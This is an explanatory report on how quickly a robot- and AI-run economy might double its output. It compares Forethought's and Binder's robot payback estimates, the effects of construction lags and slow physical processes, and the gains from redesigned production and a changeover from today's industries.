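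The tables also record dollars rather than tons or kilowatt-hours. Hamburger and colleagues considered this inadequate in principle, but doubted that anyone would collect physical data for thousands of products. Prices alone do not distort the growth rate. If the price of steel doubles, steelmakers need half as much capital per dollar of steel, but buyers need twice as many dollars' worth, so the two changes cancel. Distortion arises when one industry sells different products, or charges buyers different prices, because a dollar then buys different physical amounts.

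Capital values are a bigger concern. Binder's calculation, like the manufacturing ratio, uses the value of equipment after depreciation. If the average asset is again on the books at 60% of the price of a new one, and yearly spending on repairs stays the same, the free-labour rate falls from 0.61 to 0.37 and the doubling time rises to 1.9 years. Newer equipment would need less replacement, which would offset part of this slowdown.

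Growth this fast doesn't require consumers to double their purchases every year, because in the fastest-growing mix most of the customers are other producers. Mines buy excavators, excavator makers buy steel, and steelmakers buy ore. The owners only have to want a larger capital stock, whether for later consumption, profit or military power. Binder also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumers would have uses for at least three doublings.

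Owners may still choose not to grow this fast, or governments may forbid it. Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who accepted that Binder had shown such growth to be possible, but thought his work revealed very little about how likely it was. Binder argues that regulation would be hard to sustain, because production could move to any country that allowed it and the profits would be enormous. That is a political judgement, which can't be tested with input-output tables.

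## Doubling times from robot prices and robot output

Robots are a small item in the input-output model. Another method calculates the payback time of the robot alone:

payback time = cost of a robot / value of the work it does in a year.

A robot's work is worth what an employer would pay people to do it. If a robot's earnings could always buy another robot at the same price, the number of robots would double in one payback time. That condition fails once robots become numerous, because somebody has to build the factories that make them.

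### Forethought's five months

Forethought imagines humanoid robots that can do any physical task as well as a person, cost the same as today's models and are directed by an unlimited supply of AI systems. American manual labourers earn about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because robots can work day and night, and by two because AI could direct them as well as the most productive workers direct themselves. Each robot would then do $240,000 of work a year and, if it cost $100,000, would pay for itself in five months.

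The cost is a round figure from a range of $30,000 to $150,000. Payback times across that range run from about six weeks to seven and a half months. Forethought's summary table inverts this formula, as it does the manufacturing ratio, and divides the wage by the cost of the robot.

Forethought considers five months too short, and its main correction is for the cost of factories. A robot's price already includes a charge for the factory that made it, but the manufacturer amortises the factory's cost, spreading it over many years of production, which is too long a period for a fast-growing economy.

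Suppose a factory costs $1 billion, lasts ten years and makes 10,000 robots a year. It makes 100,000 robots in its lifetime, so the factory cost per robot is $10,000. If the number of robots doubles every year, a second factory of the same size has to be ready after one year. Its cost has to be covered by the sale of the 10,000 robots made that year, which comes to $100,000 per robot. The first factory can run for another nine years, but the economy needs both.

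If the robot cost $100,000 before, it now costs $190,000, and the payback time rises from five months to nine and a half. More generally, let f be the share of the price that pays for factories and T the doubling time in years. The robot's earnings over one doubling have to cover its new cost:

240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − f + 10f/T).

Solving for T gives the doubling times below. The last column halves all the costs.

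| Share of price that pays for factories | Doubling time | Doubling time at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 7 months |
| One third | 16 months | 11 months |
| Half | 19 months | 13 months |
| All | 24 months | 17 months |

Forethought reasons that a two-year doubling would be affordable, because robots would earn about six times as much in two years as in five months (the ratio is actually 4.8) while factory costs would rise only fivefold. This treats the robot's whole price as factory cost. The real share is probably below a third, even including suppliers' factories such as motor plants and steel mills, because capital receives about a third of all income in the economy and part of that is profit. The amortisation correction alone therefore supports a doubling time of roughly 10 to 16 months.

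The other correction is for the extra cost of building quickly. Building a factory now takes one to two years, and Forethought says that doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster and at a much higher cost. Fifty times looks too high, because a factory built in ten weeks, five to ten times faster than now, would leave almost twelve weeks to make robots. Even this would be expensive, whereas a two-year doubling would require little hurry. With both corrections, Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years.

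Forethought then shortens the estimate again, halving the doubling time to "about 1 year or less". It assumes, without a measurement, that half of what a robot costs today pays for human mental work, such as engineering and management, so cheap AI would halve the cost. Once factories are included, however, halving the cost shortens the doubling time by less than half, as the table shows, because faster growth leaves fewer robots to pay for each new factory.

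Forethought's summaries of this result differ. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", and in the forum version the machines copy themselves about once a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The appendix also lists reasons to expect faster growth: people would still be helping, and existing factories could switch to making robots. These reasons favour the shorter end of the one-to-two-year range. The only support for a longer time is the two-year doublings of products such as solar panels. The calculation therefore fits "on the order of a year" better, although Forethought trusts this method less than the manufacturing ratio.

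### Binder's six weeks

Binder uses the same method with a cheaper robot. He expects humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars if they are made in the same volumes as cars, because both contain metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. The robot in his example costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. If it works all 8,760 hours of the year, it does about $260,000 of work and pays for itself in six weeks.

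The difference from Forethought's five months comes almost entirely from the robot's price. The two estimates of the value of a robot's yearly work are within 10% of each other, though Binder uses a higher wage and longer hours, while Forethought assumes that each robot is twice as productive as an average labourer. At a price of $100,000, Binder's robot would pay for itself in four and a half months.

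For mental work, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an even shorter payback time, about a week for a server that replaces 130 workers. It assumes that the server, at about 30 quadrillion calculations a second, matches 30 human brains and runs continuously, while people work about 2,000 hours a year. The figures in its appendix imply a longer payback time of about 17 days, because the server costs $425,000 and 130 workers at $70,000 a year cost $9.1 million. If matching a worker took a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range of published estimates, payback would take nearly five years.

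### Why the economy can't double in six weeks

A robot that does $260,000 of work in a year doesn't make $260,000 worth of robots by itself. It works with lathes, furnaces, buildings and power plants, which also have to double. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes, robots are only about 1.4% of output. Even if robots and computing were free, that economy would take 1.1 years to double at current utilisation.

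The manufacturing ratio gives a similar result. At Binder's price, robots to replace every worker in US manufacturing would add about $0.14 trillion to the sector's $5.4 trillion of capital, and the doubling time, before accounting for wear, would rise from 1.4 to 1.5 years. At Forethought's price, they would cost about $0.5 trillion, and the doubling time would be 1.6 years. Cutting the price of a robot by 70% shortens the doubling time by little more than a month, because nearly all the capital is in the plants.

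The six-week payback also depends on today's wages. While robots are scarce, each can earn what a person would have earned. As they multiply, employers no longer have to pay human wages for the work, and a robot's earnings fall. At von Neumann's prices and a growth rate of 0.79 per year, Binder's $30,000 robot would earn about $24,000 a year after wear and take 15 months to pay for itself. The first buyers could earn the $260,000, which would give them a strong reason to order as many robots as the factories could make.

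### How fast robot production grows now

The number of robots can still grow much faster than the economy for a time. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast yearly production had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
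|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |

The figure for humanoids is the least reliable guide to the future, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity rather than useful work. Quadrupeds are already used commercially in inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers now sell basic models for about $1,600. Robotic arms do most of the factory work done by robots, but their market is established, and sales follow investment in car and electronics plants.

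Humanoid production could double about five more times before it ran short of reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that present world output of precision reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. Reducer makers could expand production, since reducers need neither clean rooms nor the precision of computer chips.

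Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how much faster robot production could grow if robots suddenly became useful. In the Second World War, the yearly growth factor for American fighter aircraft production rose from 1.25 to 2.8. In the cases most like robotics, this factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. With similar increases, production of quadruped robots would double every five to eight months, and production of established robot types every 10 to 16 months.

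Their scenario begins with a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Annual output would double every 9 to 12 months in the lower range and every 6 to 8 months in the higher one. People would still run the factories, so this growth does not depend on robots building robots.

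These rates match or exceed the estimates for a whole machine economy, but they apply to only one product. Ten million humanoids at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, about 6% of what US manufacturers delivered to other buyers in 2022. Existing mines and power plants could probably supply an industry of that size without doubling themselves, but they couldn't do so through many further doublings.

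### What humanoids cost and do in late 2026

Production has kept growing quickly. The market research firm IDC counted almost 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 for the year so far, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030. If shipments for all of 2026 are twice the first half's, they would have to double about once a year to reach that forecast, which is half the speed of the recent trend.

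IDC put the market at more than $740 million in the first half, or about $30,000 a robot, the same as Binder's price. Revenue grew less than the number shipped, so the average price fell by about a fifth in a year. But the average depends on which machines count as humanoids. 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports that Frost & Sullivan, a rival firm, counted 36,000 sold for $540 million in the same six months, or $15,000 each.

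Small robots pull these averages down. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half, but only 921 were full-size, according to РБК-Україна's *Гуманоїд кожні 10 хвилин*. Those 921 brought in $83 million, or about $90,000 each. So Forethought's $100,000 is closer than Binder's $30,000 to the present price of robots large enough to take over factory jobs. Binder's figure is a forecast for mass production, and he notes that Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000.

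Evidence about the other half of the formula, the work a humanoid does in a year, is much weaker. 凤凰网 reported that 69% of shipments in the first half went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data, down from 84% in 2025. Counterpoint says the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage. It says one maker's robots, which load machines and assemble parts in customers' plants, are contributing steadily more to production, but IT之家's account gives no figure for output per robot.

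Battery life doesn't have to stop robots from working around the clock. UBTech claims that its new Walker S3 can work eight-hour shifts and change batteries in about 30 seconds without stopping, according to *Представлен UBTech Walker S3* (2026). Speed, errors and breakdowns matter more. With labour at $30 an hour in both cases, the table compares a robot that works nonstop at a person's pace with a hypothetical one that works eight hours a day at half that pace.

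| Price of robot | Payback, nonstop at full pace | Payback, eight hours a day at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 3 weeks | 4 months |
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| $90,000 | 4 months | 2 years |

None of these times allows for repairs or for the robot wearing out. A robot with a two-year payback that lasted only two years would earn just enough to replace itself, so the number of robots would not grow.

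UBTech already uses humanoid robots to help make humanoid robots at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China. They unload pallets, supply the production lines and move materials, while robotic arms and other equipment assist with final assembly, according to Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi*. People work alongside them. The company says the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, so the plant could make about 50,000 a year if it ran nonstop and its suppliers kept up.

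## Construction delays and physical process times

The plant in Liuzhou can finish a robot every ten minutes, but builders usually need a year or two to put up a factory. The lag is the time between committing an input, such as a steel beam, and the finished capital starting to produce. Lags slow a growing economy because capital tied up in unfinished projects can't help make more capital.

### Growth with a lag

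Suppose owners reinvest all output, nothing wears out, and output takes L years to become working capital. The capital that starts work today was then made L years ago, by a smaller stock:

yearly increase in K at time t = A × K(t − L).

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, its size L years ago was exp(−gL) times its size today. Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

g = A·exp(−gL).

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so the simplest way to solve it is by trial. With A at 1 per year and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.70 makes the right side exp(−0.35), or 0.705, which is close to the guess. The table gives the results for more productive capital.

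| Output per unit of capital (per year) | Doubling time without lag | Growth rate with half-year lag (per year) | Doubling time with half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.65 | 3 months |

Making capital ten times as productive makes the economy grow less than four times as fast. Another tenfold increase in productivity, from 10 to 100, would only raise the growth rate from 2.65 to 5.7.

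A lag much shorter than the doubling time slows growth only a little. With A at 1, a one-month lag lowers the growth rate from 1.00 to 0.93. Once the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, growth depends mainly on the lag, and better machines help less and less. With A at 1 and a half-year lag, doubling A raises growth to 1.13, while halving the lag raises it only to 0.82. With A at 10 and the same lag, halving the lag helps more, raising growth to 3.8, compared with 3.5 from doubling A.

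### Lags in the US input-output model

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds lags to his model of the US economy by multiplying the capital each industry needs by exp(gL), where g is the growth rate and L is the lag. Because this factor depends on the growth rate, he guesses a rate, solves the model, and repeats with the resulting rate until it stops changing.

Existing figures for capital include the cost of waiting at ordinary interest rates. At 5% interest, a two-year delay adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the capital stock would grow almost fivefold during those two years, so the same delay costs far more.

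The table gives growth rates per year at emergency utilisation, including the cost of robots and computing but not costlier mining and fuel.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

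A six-month lag for structures alone lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 years to one year, and a two-year lag lengthens it to 1.4 years. Equipment lags lengthen it about as much, because structures and equipment each make up roughly half of the capital the economy needs. With six-month lags for both, the model gives a growth rate of 0.58 per year, which is a doubling time of about 1.2 years. The one-sector equation gives almost the same growth rate, 0.59, if A is 0.79 and L is half a year.

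The lags in the table are average waits, and they are about half as long as construction times because the first materials to arrive on a building site wait for the whole project and the last hardly wait at all. A two-year lag therefore corresponds to a project that takes about four years. Similarly, machines with a one-year payback time take about a year to double if a copy produces nothing until it is complete. Their output waits half a year on average, and the lag equation gives a doubling time of 0.985 years.

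The average wait between spending and production is half the construction time only if spending is spread evenly. It is shorter when the most expensive machines arrive last. Testing after construction lengthens it, because the whole plant has to wait for the tests. With even spending, a factory that takes six months to build and three months to test has an average wait of six months, compared with three months without the tests.

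Binder's benchmark for fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days. He thinks robot crews working nonstop could build most structures in three to six months, which would make the average lag three months at most. For his headline growth rates, he more cautiously assumes an average lag of six months, which corresponds to about a year of construction.

Large projects take longer than that today. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for a data centre, two to three for a very large one or a power plant, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. But even if every structure took four years to build, the economy would double in about a year and a half at the growth rates in the last column. This fits Binder's August 2026 article, which puts the doubling time with construction lags at "well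 under two years".

### Delays that better organisation could remove

Lead times are a poor guide to the lags in the growth equation, because much of a lead time can pass before anyone commits materials. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one because there are too few factories to keep up with orders. An order uses no steel or copper while it waits in the queue. A machine economy that expected to grow would build more transformer factories in advance.

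Permits cause a similar delay if the builder waits for approval before starting work. The owner can reduce this delay by applying for the next ten sites while crews are working on the first. A licence granted only after construction slows growth much more, because a finished plant then stands idle.

Longer working hours can also shorten construction. At the present 40 hours a week, a year-long job takes about 2,100 hours of work. Crews working around the clock could finish it in a little over 12 weeks if deliveries kept up and nothing had to dry, harden or cool. Those processes already continue through nights and weekends, so longer shifts do not shorten them.

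### When a slow step limits growth

Latency is the time one item takes to pass through a process, and throughput is the number of items that come out each day. A kiln that fires each batch for ten days delivers one batch every ten days. Ten such kilns, started a day apart, deliver a batch every day, so throughput is ten times as high, but the latency is still ten days.

A slow step can therefore produce any quantity if the economy builds enough equipment for it. It still slows growth, because the extra kilns add to the capital stock, which lowers A, and the time goods spend inside them adds to the lag. The effect of this delay depends on the share of the economy's inputs that passes through the slow step.

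If an economy doubles every four weeks, inputs that must wait four weeks before use have to supply an economy twice the present size. Producers must therefore put in twice as much as they currently take out. More generally, a wait multiplies the inputs needed by 2^(wait / doubling time). The table applies this formula to a four-week wait.

| Doubling time of the economy | Multiple of the inputs that wait | Increase in total inputs if 5% of them wait |
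|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| 3 months | 1.24 | 1.2% |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 5% |
| 1 week | 16 | 75% |

A month-long process hardly matters to an economy that doubles in a year, unless everything else has to stop for it, but it would be a serious obstacle to one that doubled in a week.

### Steps that chemistry and heat make slow

Several common industrial processes take days, weeks or months for physical reasons:

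| Process | Usual time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching 75% of its strength | 7 days | Cement reacts slowly with water |
| Heating a new furnace lining | 1–2 weeks | Fast heating cracks the lining |
| Electrorefining copper and nickel | About a week | A stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes |
| Baking carbon and graphite blocks | Weeks | Fast heating cracks the blocks |
| Cooling very large castings | Days to weeks | Uneven cooling warps or cracks the metal |
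| Solidifying a single-crystal turbine blade | 2–3 days | Faster cooling spoils the crystal |
| Polishing a mirror for chip-printing machines | Weeks | Each round of polishing needs a new measurement |
| Making an advanced chip from a bare wafer | About 3 months | Thousands of steps follow one another |

Concrete delays other construction work because floors can't carry loads and walls can't support a roof until it has hardened, according to *Concrete’s Greatest Weakness is Time* (2026). The usual 28-day wait is a convention, since concrete gains most of its strength in the first week and continues to strengthen for months or years. Heat, finer cement and drier mixes speed up hardening.

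*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, lists about a month of concrete curing among the delays that AI can't shorten. The engineer would reconsider if somebody found a way to reach full strength in hours. But the speed of the reaction between cement and water depends on conditions such as temperature. Pang, Bentz and Meyer measured the early reaction in four types of cement at different temperatures and, in some tests, different pressures. The curves nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled time by a single factor for each condition. If heat made the reaction run four times as fast, for example, concrete would reach its 28-day state in a week.

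Even without faster curing, builders could avoid much of the wait. Foundations are poured first, so little other capital sits idle while they cure. Factories can cast beams and wall panels beforehand and let them harden while crews prepare the ground, and a steel frame needs no curing. Concrete sets a minimum construction time of perhaps a week or two for many buildings, far below the year that Binder's headline rates assume.

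Heating a furnace lining ties up more capital because it comes at the end, when the rest of the plant is already complete. Two weeks of heating add less than 3% to the capital that furnaces need if the economy doubles every year, but nearly 40% if it doubles every month. Graphite baking also affects a large share of some plants. Carbon blocks can account for more than half of the energy used to build an aluminium smelting cell, but they can bake while crews build the rest of the cell, so the baking ties up only the blocks.

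Electrorefining purifies copper by dissolving it in a liquid and depositing it on metal plates with an electric current. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts world copper production at 23 million tons a year. If all of it spent a week in the refining tanks, they would hold about 0.44 million tons at any time, compared with about 800 million tons mined throughout history. Refined copper and nickel account for only about 4% of the energy in a solar power system designed for rapid growth, so a week of refining has little effect on the doubling time, even if the whole system could double in a few weeks.

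Large castings often have substitutes. Builders can weld a machine frame from steel plates, or bolt it together from smaller castings that cool sooner. Engineers can also avoid materials that require slow crystal growth. Modern power converters use switches made of silicon carbide, whose crystals grow slowly, but ordinary silicon can do the same job if the converter has a magnetic core about 2.7 times heavier. The extra material is worth using when saving time matters more than saving material.

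The website *Counting Atoms* claims that gas-turbine production needs four to five years to double because each single-crystal blade takes 48 to 72 hours to solidify and new foundries spend two to three years reducing their reject rates. The solidification time can't explain the delay, because a furnace that casts one batch every three days completes about 120 batches a year, and two furnaces complete twice as many. Nearly all of the delay must come from building foundries and learning to run them, and more experienced managers might shorten that work. An economy could also do without these blades if it got its electricity from solar panels.

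According to the same website, output of the machines that print the most advanced chips takes five to seven years to double because each mirror takes weeks to polish. But more polishing machines could work on more mirrors at once, so the limit would have to come from the supply of polishing and measuring equipment, or of people who know how to use it.

### Chip factories

Chips are the strongest case for long physical delays because several delays come one after another. The Samsung engineer says a cutting-edge factory takes two to four years to build. The machines that print the chips take four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. Engineers then run wafers, study the defects and adjust the process, which has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips.

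The engineer concludes that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to only about 17–18% over the next two to three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five. The engineer calls this estimate "ultimately a guess". The article is also inconsistent about a central figure. It gives the output of the only manufacturer of advanced printing machines as 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another.

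A small effect over two to three years is still plausible, because a factory that takes three years to build can't contribute in that period if construction starts after automation arrives. Over a longer period, construction time doesn't explain growth as slow as 14%. If chip factories produce output worth only half their cost each year, and their owners reinvest all of it, the lag equation implies that the average lag would have to exceed ten years to hold growth to 14%. Chip capacity grows slowly now mainly because owners don't reinvest everything in more chip factories, whether for lack of customers, money or equipment.

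Slow chip factories would slow the whole economy less than they slowed computing. If the factories' capital sat idle for an average of two years before use, an economy growing at 0.59 per year would need about 3.3 times as much of it. Making all robots and computing about 3.3 times as expensive would lower growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to about 0.67 per year, based on interpolation between Binder's central and tenfold-cost cases. This estimate overstates the cost of robot bodies, which are mostly metal and motors, but leaves out the chips in vehicles and other machinery.

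Every wafer spends three months in production, but some of the engineer's other delays occur only with a new design. Manufacturers run equipment for weeks or months to find faults that appear only with time, and analysis cannot reveal those faults sooner. An economy could skip many of these tests by copying a proven factory, but if it kept improving its chips, it would have to repeat the tests for each new generation or keep building the old design until the new one was ready.

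## Production redesigned for cheap labour, and the changeover from today's economy

The input-output growth rates so far assume that industries keep their 2017 production methods and robots take over the workers' jobs. Binder calls this conservative, because companies chose those methods for human workers at human wages. They bought machines to save labour, built offices for their staff and, since borrowing was cheap, preferred equipment that would last for decades. In the third part of his series, he estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if it changed its methods without inventing anything new.

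He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year, or a doubling time of about a year, with equipment running at emergency utilisation. This rate includes the cost of robots and computing, and a separate delay for each industry. He assumes that nobody waits for permits and that robot crews match the fastest construction on record. He also cuts most production times to a third, so an advanced chip would take 30 days to make instead of 90. That is optimistic for steps whose speed is limited by chemistry or heat.

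### Changes that need no new technology

A mining company with human staff needs offices, lunches, payroll software and trucks with cabs. Binder went through everything that industries buy and removed what only people use. He also took 10% off the cost of factory buildings and vehicles, which would no longer need changing rooms, car parks or dashboards. With these cuts, growth rises from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, and the doubling time falls to nine and a half months. Offices account for the largest saving, followed by management and administrative services. Binder trusts this adjustment more than his others, though parts of it are guesswork. For example, an automated company would still need audits and investment decisions but no advice on employment law, and he has only a crude estimate of how much legal and accounting spending would remain.

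Better management would add less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Research that Binder cites attributes about a third of the differences between plants to management, research, computing and education, and he assumes AI could close only that third of the gap. Output from the same inputs would then rise by about 12% in manufacturing, and he assumes 10% elsewhere.

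He assumes that half of this gain comes from saving labour, which is already cheap, and half from saving all inputs equally. Nobody has measured this split directly. Cutting every input by 6% in the earlier two-industry economy would raise its growth from 0.625 to 0.68 per year. These figures give little support to Forethought's guess that AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, unless those managers could run plants far better than the best people do now.

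Cheaper, less durable equipment could matter more. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so nearly all the machine's output arrives too late to matter. Suppose two machines produce the same amount, but one costs 100 and lasts 30 years while the other costs 60 and lasts ten. If T is a machine's life and r is the return that its owner could earn elsewhere, its yearly cost is

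price × r / (1 − exp(−rT)).

In a fast-growing economy r is close to the growth rate, because the owner could have put the same resources into growth.

| Machine | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 100, lasts 30 years | 6.4 | 70 |
| Costs 60, lasts 10 years | 7.6 | 42 |

The durable machine is cheaper to own today, but the short-lived one costs 40% less in the fast-growing economy. Binder also discussed the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure in his interview with Moorhouse.

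Engineers could cut the capital that production needs only so far, because a foundation still has to bear its load and a power line has to carry its current. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate a limit for each type of equipment and structure, but no measurements support the figures. At those limits, growth would rise from 0.68 to slightly below 0.85 per year, and about half of the gain would come from cheaper buildings. Binder is unsure that engineers could reach these limits, but thinks a uniform 10% cut in capital is probably conservative.

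The remaining change is to use more labour with each machine. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a person's work for about 8% of the present wage, which makes labour 12.5 times cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far producers respond. If labour becomes n times cheaper relative to machinery, they use n^σ times as much labour per machine.

| Elasticity | Labour per machine if wages fall 10% | Labour per machine if wages fall 92% |
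|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.4 | 4% more | 2.7 times as much |
| 0.6 | 7% more | 4.6 times as much |
| 1 | 11% more | 12.5 times as much |

Economists estimate the elasticity from small differences in wages. An elasticity of 0.4 is hard to distinguish from 0.6 when wages change by a tenth, but the two give very different results when wages fall almost to zero. The elasticity may also change as wages fall, since a producer who has already replaced the easiest machines with labour may find the rest hard to replace. In Binder's central case, half the industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously.

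All four changes together give growth of 1.28 per year with moderate redesign of equipment, or 1.41 with redesign up to Claude's limits. These rates are more sensitive to delays than the original rate of 0.68. In the one-sector lag equation, the fall from 0.79 without delays to 0.68 corresponds to an average lag of about 11 weeks. If that lag doubled, growth with 2017 methods would fall by 12%, to 0.60, while growth with all four changes and moderate redesign would fall by 17%, to 1.06.

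### Methods from 1947 to 2017

Old input-output tables are evidence of what producers can do when labour is cheap. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill employs fifty workers where a 2017 mill employs five, but it uses less capital per ton of steel. The earlier finding that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947 still holds when offices and staff services are removed from every year's table.

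He then tests what an economy could do if it chose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Each year is like an island with its own methods. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each must provide its own construction and business services. An island that smelts aluminium with 1972 methods must therefore also build its smelters with them.

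Of the 398 industries in the 2017 table, 97 make products similar enough to compare with at least some earlier years. Binder's most reliable comparisons use physical quantities such as tons and kilowatt-hours, while the least reliable, mostly between 1987 and 2017, use only sales adjusted for inflation. The fastest-growing economy uses the oldest tables for many heavy industrial goods and the 1987 table for most of its machinery.

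| Production methods, with shortened delays | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and staff services | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Best of any year, most reliable comparisons only, without offices and staff services | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Best of any year, all 97 industries, with three changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

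The last row leaves out the estimate for using more labour per machine, because the old tables already reflect such methods. It is still the least certain row. Binder assumes that plants in every year could have extended their hours as much as plants in 2017 could. If factories in 1947 already worked longer shifts, his method exaggerates their advantage. The figures also use depreciated values. American companies had invested little during the Depression, so much of their equipment in 1947 may have been old and valued at far less than it would cost to build a copy.

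Binder's allowance of 90 days to harvest and mill existing trees is another weak point. Allowing a year instead would change the growth rates from combining old and new methods by 0.15 to 0.45 per year, which could lower the highest estimates to about 1.2 to 1.7. Trees take far longer than a year to grow, so an economy that kept doubling would have to replace timber with other materials.

Binder's central range for all of this is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He did not recalculate the rising cost of mining for the new methods, and the range assumes that owners reinvest everything. If they consumed some of the output instead, the doubling time would lengthen to 7 to 14 months, using the earlier discount rate of 10% and η of 1.5.

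### How today's economy would change over

An economy can grow at these rates only once it has the right mix of industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder begins with a simple model of the changeover. Investors put a share i of today's yearly output Y into a new, fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g, so its capital K increases each year by

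gK + iY.

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, this takes

(1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i) years.

The United States invests about 13% of its output in structures, equipment and housing. If investors diverted all of that to the automated sector, with the sector's growth rate g at 0.6 per year and k at 3, output would double in 4.5 years. If they diverted only 0.1% of output, it would double in 12.5 years. Cutting investment about a hundredfold adds only eight years because the automated sector soon outgrows what investors put in. The sector's growth rate matters more than the amount invested. Raising g to 1.28, the rate with all four changes, would cut the doubling time with full investment from 4.5 years to 2.7.

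A more detailed model covers 71 industries. A planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and which industries get new equipment. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and investment can use only what remains after materials, repairs and consumption. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels, and all additional output goes into growth. The planner aims for the fastest-growing mix of industries. The turnpike theorem implies that a planner with some other goal far in the future would begin in much the same way.

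Machinery and metal output starts so low that it doubles within months. Construction takes longer to double, and utilities, which Binder uses to measure energy output, take longest. Power plants need a lot of capital, and energy is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare output to redirect.

| Scenario, without construction delays | Long-run growth rate (per year) | Years until energy output is 2× | 4× | 8× |
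|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilisation | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing included, current utilisation | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing included, emergency utilisation | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The doublings get shorter as the economy approaches its fastest-growing mix. At emergency utilisation, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the long-run doubling time of just under one year.

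The first doubling time in the last row, 2.4 years, is too short for any real economy. Owners would have to save more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth, with no rise in living standards, and buildings would have to appear instantly. The next table relaxes both assumptions and applies the same lag to every industry.

| Share of output that owners save | Years to double energy output, no lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
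|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Saving more than about 70% brings almost no benefit, because the industries that make machinery can't expand fast enough to use the extra savings. With a 50% saving rate and a half-year lag, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. Once delays are included, that estimate depends on running equipment day and night.

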